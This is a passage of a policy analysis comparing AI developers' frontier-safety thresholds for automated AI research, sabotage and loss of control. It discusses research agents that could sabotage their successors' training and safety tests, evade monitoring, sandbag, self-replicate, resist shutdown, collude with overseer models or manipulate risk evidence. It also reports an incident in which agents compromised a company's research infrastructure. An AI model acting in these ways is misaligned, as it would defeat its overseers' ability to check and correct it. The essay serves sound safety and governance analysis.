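Anthropic also relied on its staff's opinions when it judged Claude Opus 4.6, but reached the opposite result. The model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so they could no longer rule out that it met AI R&D-4. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

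OpenAI's and Anthropic's survey results can both be right, even without allowing for the nine months between them, because the surveys asked different questions. OpenAI asked which kind of help researchers would rather have, while Anthropic asked whether a model could do someone's job. Researchers could easily prefer help from a model that writes excellent code but has to be told what to do next, and still judge that it couldn't do the job. Both surveys were very small, and both companies surveyed their own employees, who have an interest in how the models are seen. Anthropic's employees at least had to consider a specific job they knew well.

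Anthropic abandoned the AI R&D-4 threshold later that month, so models after Opus 4.6 have not been judged against it. They face the much higher Automated R&D threshold, which is assessed mainly by how fast the company is progressing rather than by what a model can do. The most important evidence is METR's October assessment, which estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. That is close to the speedup Anthropic's threshold requires, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has reached it.

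METR's work is a better check than a staff survey because METR is outside Anthropic and looked at results as well as activity. Its work still depended on what Anthropic chose to show it.

Google DeepMind has published two negative results for its Gemini models. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level, including the two for AI research. In October 2026, it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D in its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon.

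The phrase "end-to-end" excludes speedups on single tasks that do not make the whole process faster. It also makes this the most direct of the three companies' judgments, because it concerns the pace of progress itself. But "significant" has no number attached, so Google DeepMind could have seen the same 17% difference as in OpenAI's index, or a larger one, and still given the same answer. If AI had sped up progress at Google as much as METR estimates it did at Anthropic, Google DeepMind would have found it difficult to call that insignificant.

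### What else could companies publish?

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research in practice. They said the same of the consequences, such as whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. The measures they proposed include how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert the people in charge of them, and how much of a company's research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people.

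OpenAI now publishes something related to each of these.

| Proposed measure | What OpenAI has published | What would complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Daily AI use by median and 90th-percentile researchers, at customer prices | Total spending at actual cost, with the payroll beside it |
| How researchers divide their time | Documented workweeks by research area; agents' output by type of task | Hours spent on choosing experiments, coding and checking agents' work |
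| Subversion by AI systems | An account of the July incident in which agents compromised its research infrastructure; rates of flagged behavior in simulations | A regular count of real incidents, with the amount of agent work they came from |

The second measure has produced the most useful result for safety researchers so far. Between January and September, the documented workweeks that OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, and the absolute increase was the largest of any major research area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and to researchers moving from other work. Growth picked up after the July incident. This measures effort and does not show whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities. If agents help more with capability research than with safety, the gap could widen even as more people work on safety.

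For the third measure, OpenAI reran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the total number of incidents also depends on how much work agents do, and agents' working time at OpenAI grew 11-fold between May and October. If the rate of misbehavior halves while work grows 11-fold, the number of incidents rises more than fivefold.

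OpenAI wants governments to require companies to track and report such indicators. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also recommended that independent organizations collect them, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic. An independent group could ask researchers at every company the same question. The current results, 27 out of 28 at OpenAI and 0 out of 16 at Anthropic, come from different questions.

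## Which systems fall between the labels and the thresholds?

An AI system could do most of a developer's research without reaching any threshold for full automation. Suppose a company's AI agents write nearly all of its code, run its experiments and draft its results, while people choose the questions and check the answers. Suppose also that the staff get as much done as if they worked three times faster. The system is then a 3x AI, and by Greenblatt's formula AI progress is about 1.6 times as fast. If the company put enough of the extra labor into safety, the agents could substantially reduce the risk from later AI, which would make them transformatively useful.

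These agents could not replace the whole staff, so they would not meet Anthropic's replacement condition, Google DeepMind's automation level or OpenAI's definition of Critical. They also would not meet Anthropic's other condition, which is doubling the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's acceleration level might apply if the company considered a 1.6-fold speedup "substantial". OpenAI would probably rate the agents High in self-improvement, but the only safeguard its framework attaches to that rating is tighter security.

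The agents could still do great damage. They would write the code that trains their successors and run those successors' safety tests, so they could sabotage both.

### Thresholds for sabotage and evasion

Anthropic's threshold for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" best matches this danger. Anthropic applies it to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The system must plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, and later in governments and other high-stakes settings.

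A system can cross this threshold well before anyone shows that it is dangerous, because sabotage only has to be plausible. It can also cross the threshold even if it is bad at research. For example, an agent that managed a government's classified files might cross it, although none of the researchers' labels would apply to that agent.

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a Tracked Capability Level, the lower tier in its framework, for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting where a model runs. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

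Anthropic's threshold depends on both use and ability, while Google DeepMind's depends on ability alone. The table shows how this affects three versions of the research agents.

| Version of the agents | Anthropic's threshold | Google DeepMind's level |
|---|---|---|
| Work throughout the company's code and can hide what they do | Crossed | Reached |
| Can hide what they do, but work in a sealed environment on unimportant tasks | Not crossed | Reached |
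| Work throughout the company's code, but are bad at hiding anything | Probably not crossed | Not reached |

The agents in the last row fall into a gap between the labels and the thresholds, though perhaps only temporarily. An AI that can run machine-learning experiments already has a good deal of information about how developers test and monitor models, so it is unlikely to stay bad at evasion for long.

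Both thresholds leave a larger gap because they concern what an AI might do against its developer's wishes. Perfectly obedient agents could still speed up research so much that people no longer had time to check each new model properly. If the pace of research less than doubled, neither company's thresholds would cover that danger unless Google DeepMind judged the speedup "substantial".

The responses are also fairly mild at first. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage, but accepts that the argument may initially be simple and rest mostly on what the AI cannot do. As that inability becomes harder to believe, Anthropic expects developers to add access restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence about how the AI tends to behave. Google DeepMind commits to assessing misalignment risk periodically and, if the risk is unacceptable,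 adding safeguards such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Unlike the levels for AI research, the misalignment level does not require a safety case.

### OpenAI's Research Categories

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for sabotage or evasion. It lists these abilities under its Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but which OpenAI does not yet think it can treat the way it treats hacking or biology. It sets High and Critical thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

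| Research Category | What the model can do | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently on tests than in real use | Find a way around it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
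| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources | Start tracking it with High and Critical thresholds |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive people, collude with the models that oversee it, or plant weaknesses in safety code | Show that safeguards withstand it, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help create such a threat without detection | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

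The research agents fit the fourth category best. But OpenAI does not specify how much of an ability a model must have to warrant a response, and it calls the responses only "potential". Two of the responses also require the model to be rated High or Critical for something else. That condition now makes little difference, since OpenAI has rated all its GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 models at least High for biology and hacking.

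OpenAI came closer to setting a threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. The framework divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they cover risks related to self-improvement.

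Each tier combines skill at work with skill at evasion, but a model may have one without the other. The research agents, for example, might do expert work while their written reasoning stays easy to monitor. It is unclear whether they would then belong in Tier 1, which is for models whose abilities fall short of an expert's, or in Tier 2.

OpenAI has begun to monitor systems like the research agents before they reach a threshold. In August 2026, it required monitoring whenever models "of Sol capability or higher" used tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High for self-improvement, so the rule applied to models below OpenAI's first research threshold. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools.

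This is better protection than the framework requires, but OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company under pressure to save chips might cut back on monitoring, and OpenAI could do so without amending its published thresholds. It has said it will bring the new safeguards into the Preparedness Framework.

### Top experts and AI far beyond them

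Many methods for supervising AI depend on people being able to understand its work. Suppose one system is as good as the best human researchers, and another designs experiments that none of those researchers can follow. Experts checking a sample of the work might catch sabotage by the first system but would probably miss sabotage by the second.

Researchers, including Greenblatt and Google DeepMind's safety researchers, often say that their plans apply only to the first kind of system or to AI slightly beyond it.

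None of the three main frameworks marks the point where AI becomes far more capable than top experts. Anthropic has no research threshold above Automated R&D. Google DeepMind calls its top threshold "ML R&D automation level 1" but has not defined a level 2. OpenAI's leading indicator for its Critical threshold is a superhuman research scientist, which could be slightly or enormously better than a human one.

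Tier 3 in OpenAI's governance document is closest to the missing threshold. OpenAI puts a model there if it is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so good at evasion that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule it out. This separates expert-level AI from AI that is better than any expert, but it doesn't separate AI that is slightly better from AI that is far beyond human understanding, which is where most research plans would fail.

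A framework might not need a higher threshold if its requirements became harder to meet as AI improved. Anthropic's may be like this, because it asks for a strong argument rather than a fixed list of controls. For example, an argument that relied on people reviewing the AI's code would fail once people could no longer understand the code. Anthropic also warns that AI at the Automated R&D threshold might be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, so developers should consider whether the AI had manipulated the evidence.

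This approach is weak because someone has to notice when the argument fails, and Anthropic's regular risk reports may be six months apart. A threshold above top-expert level would at least give the company a specific reason to re-examine the argument between reports.

### Research in energy, robotics and weapons

Anthropic is concerned about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as in AI, but a model can cross the Automated R&D threshold only through its effect on AI research.

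A model that could do all the work of a leading robotics team but was no better than its predecessors at AI research would fit Anthropic's general description of the danger without crossing the threshold. TAI has to be able to do any remote job, which includes much of the design work in robotics and energy, so a research plan for TAI would cover abilities that Anthropic's tests leave out.

When Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI R&D in 2024, it suggested that the ability to do AI R&D might give early warning of AI that could automate research in other fields. That is plausible because AI research is largely software work, where experiments can be quick and results are often easy to check. The warning would be less reliable for a model trained on one industry's private data, because the model might become excellent at that industry's research first. That research would probably still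 have to wait for people to build and test physical things, so sudden progress is less likely than in AI research.

Other thresholds cover some kinds of weapons development. Anthropic's applies to AI that can substitute for the few hundred specialists who might develop new chemical or biological weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold includes nuclear and radiological threats, but only from attackers with low to medium resources. OpenAI lists nuclear weapons as a Research Category because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, which makes the risk hard to study. None of these thresholds would apply to a powerful state that used AI to design much better missiles or drones.

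### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Two thresholds that sound similar may have very different consequences. The table compares the responses for AI research and misalignment.

| Threshold | Main response | Security | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Reports on abilities, tendencies and monitoring; a recommended argument against sabotage | No level named | Yes |
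| Anthropic: Automated R&D | Outside review of risk reports; recommended arguments about misuse, theft, insiders and misalignment | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | Periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if needed | Whatever the company judges adequate | High-risk uses |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Safety case | SL3 recommended | High-risk uses |
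| Google DeepMind: automation | Safety case | SL4 recommended | High-risk uses |
| OpenAI: High for self-improvement | Security controls | OpenAI's own High standard | Yes, including development |
| OpenAI: Critical for self-improvement | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Not specified in the framework | Yes, including development |

OpenAI's response to Critical is the most drastic, but its experience with hacking capabilities suggests a halt may be short and partial. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By August 18, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run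 was still on hold.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes stronger protections against harmful hacking and tighter isolation of the company's internal work. These measures are broadly consistent with the framework, although OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical.

Safety researchers should therefore not count on a long pause after a Critical rating to finish their methods. The pause could even interrupt their work. Many of OpenAI's research jobs stopped until the company moved them to more secure systems, although it moved safety and alignment work first. A halt over self-improvement might last longer, because better isolation can stop a model from attacking other computers but does less about a danger that comes from the research itself.

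Google DeepMind never requires a halt at its research levels, and it excludes "further development" from its safety case requirement. It could keep training a model without a safety case even after that model had automated the company's research, provided that the company considered its security adequate.

Anthropic commits to delaying its work in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the Automated R&D threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards. It makes no firm commitment for the situation that seems most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. It says it would strongly consider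 a pause in other cases too.

Once a system crosses the Automated R&D threshold, Anthropic also plans to seek outside review, but it must arrange a full review only if the public version of its risk report leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them for public comments within 30 days. They receive the report within a week of its submission to the board, so the board could consider it before their comments arrive.

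Some outside review now happens without a threshold triggering it. Anthropic already works with evaluators inside the company. In November, OpenAI agreed to give "deep access" to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The access could reveal problems with systems like the research agents, which fall below the threshold for a required review in Anthropic's policy.

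### The dispute over security

Greenblatt favors RAND's highest security level, SL5, once AI speeds up research more than fivefold, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend SL3 or SL4. OpenAI bases its controls for High models on general security standards such as ISO 27001 and does not use RAND's scale.

The disagreement starts at about the point where Anthropic recommends SL4, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If "fivefold" refers to research labor, as in Greenblatt's labels, and a quarter of the extra labor is wasted, AI progress would be about 2.2 times as fast.

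Only SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of leading cyber powers. A model that greatly accelerated AI research would be a top-priority target for a rival state, which might also have the computing power to use it. This is a good reason to prefer SL5.

Anthropic's own goal also appears to require more than SL4, at least without a credible industry-wide safety regime. At the Automated R&D threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing a model would not make even teams backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 would not be enough if one of those states made the theft a top priority. Anthropic partly resolves this by exempting groups that belong to such a regime, since they would not count as threats to each other's models. The company also plans ambitious research into "unprecedented levels of security" against the world's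 best-resourced attackers.

Google DeepMind argues for lower security levels because strict security slows research, including safety research, and achieves little if a thief can steal a similar model from a less careful developer. The company considers SL4 worthwhile for a model that can automate its research teams, but only if the whole field adopts it. It also allows itself to use a lower level if, for example, that matches the protection on other developers' similar models.

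SL5 security seems easier to justify for AI that can run research alone than for a fast assistant, even if both speed up research fivefold, because a thief who stole only the assistant's weights would lack the tools around it.

Tighter security would also provide only part of the protection that safety researchers need. RAND defines its security levels by the human attackers they can stop. Google DeepMind notes that security can help prevent a model from stealing its own weights, but acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for this. The research agents would already have permission to edit the company's code, and a high security level would not by itself show that their edits were honest.

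### Do the laws fill the gaps?

California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice set no threshold for how much AI research a model can do and leave that choice to the developer.

The legal rules set numerical thresholds for computing power and harm, but these do not help anyone decide whether an AI assists researchers or replaces them. OpenAI explains that its governance document, unlike its Preparedness Framework, relies on legal thresholds for computing power to help determine which models are covered. The document also counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Both figures are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, so the rules cover more accidents.

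The laws may still have encouraged companies to define new levels. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, including the one for AI better than the best experts, appear in the document it wrote to comply with the laws. However, the rules apply only to some internal uses. OpenAI's document covers only models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight, so it could exclude an internal research system that posed no obvious risk of doing so.

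### Proposals for new thresholds

Anthropic has suggested setting earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which could cover the research agents. Its abandoned AI R&D-4 threshold was of this kind, and OpenAI's High threshold is too. Anthropic has not said where it would set a new one.

The proposal to halt OpenAI's work at a two-month time horizon also calls for a threshold that is easier to measure. But a halt would be a far more severe consequence than anything Anthropic has in mind for an earlier threshold.

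In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation to control what companies do with new models. It would be based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

The speed limit would do the most to cover the research agents. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes it as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The wait would apply whether or not the model could replace researchers or had doubled the pace of progress. It would give evaluators time to study a model before it could influence the next one. But they could not learn during the wait how much the model would accelerate research, since that becomes clear only through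 use.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic will test a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei suggests for the law. A company that waited longer than its competitors would risk falling behind. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of tasks leading models can complete grows by roughly half in 60 days and by three quarters in 90. That risk is a good argument for a legal requirement, which would delay every company it covered.

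Amodei's last principle would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that exceeded certain capability limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This could create the missing threshold above top-expert level, but lawmakers would have to define it. The same problem has led Anthropic to revise its own threshold twice since April.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a stricter limit. According to Common Dreams, their bill would ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". The ban would start near the point where many safety plans stop working. Whether humans can control a system depends on its ability and the control methods available, so a test for the ban would have to consider both. Amodei opposes a general pause or ban as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

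In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that Amodei's plan assumes good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, adding thresholds would help only if developers were prepared to stop when they had no adequate safeguard.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have made the most direct proposal for the missing upper threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want shared standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded human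 understanding.

One proposal is to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Such a number would make it easy to define a series of limits, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research while its perplexity stayed the same. The proposal is more promising where it makes the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor the model, because many safety methods rely on their being able to do so.

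OpenAI has also suggested requirements that apply at each stage of development rather than at a given level of ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's long-term goal is for this documentation to become a full safety case. Under such a rule, a system that fell between two thresholds would still be reviewed.

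### Why leave thresholds flexible?

Developers have already set thresholds that turned out to be in the wrong place, such as Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-replication. If a law had fixed that threshold, Anthropic might have had to spend its security budget on guarding against self-replication while its staff came to rely on AI for research, which the original policy did not address.

Tests become outdated too. Anthropic said in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. OpenAI has since retired some of its self-improvement tests, and a rule tied to one of them would soon have measured very little.

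Safeguards are just as hard to specify years ahead. Google DeepMind may choose some of its safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, so that it can respond to the threats that exist then.

These are good reasons to keep tests and safeguards flexible, but they are weaker reasons to let a company decide alone whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Those third parties could update the tests as models changed, without leaving the decision to the company that wanted to use the model.

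An early threshold also wouldn't need to be as precise if crossing it led only to an outside review. If it came too early, reviewers would spend a few weeks on a fairly safe system. A mistake would have much more serious consequences if the threshold stopped development, so developers have more reason to keep that threshold's definition open until they understand the danger better.
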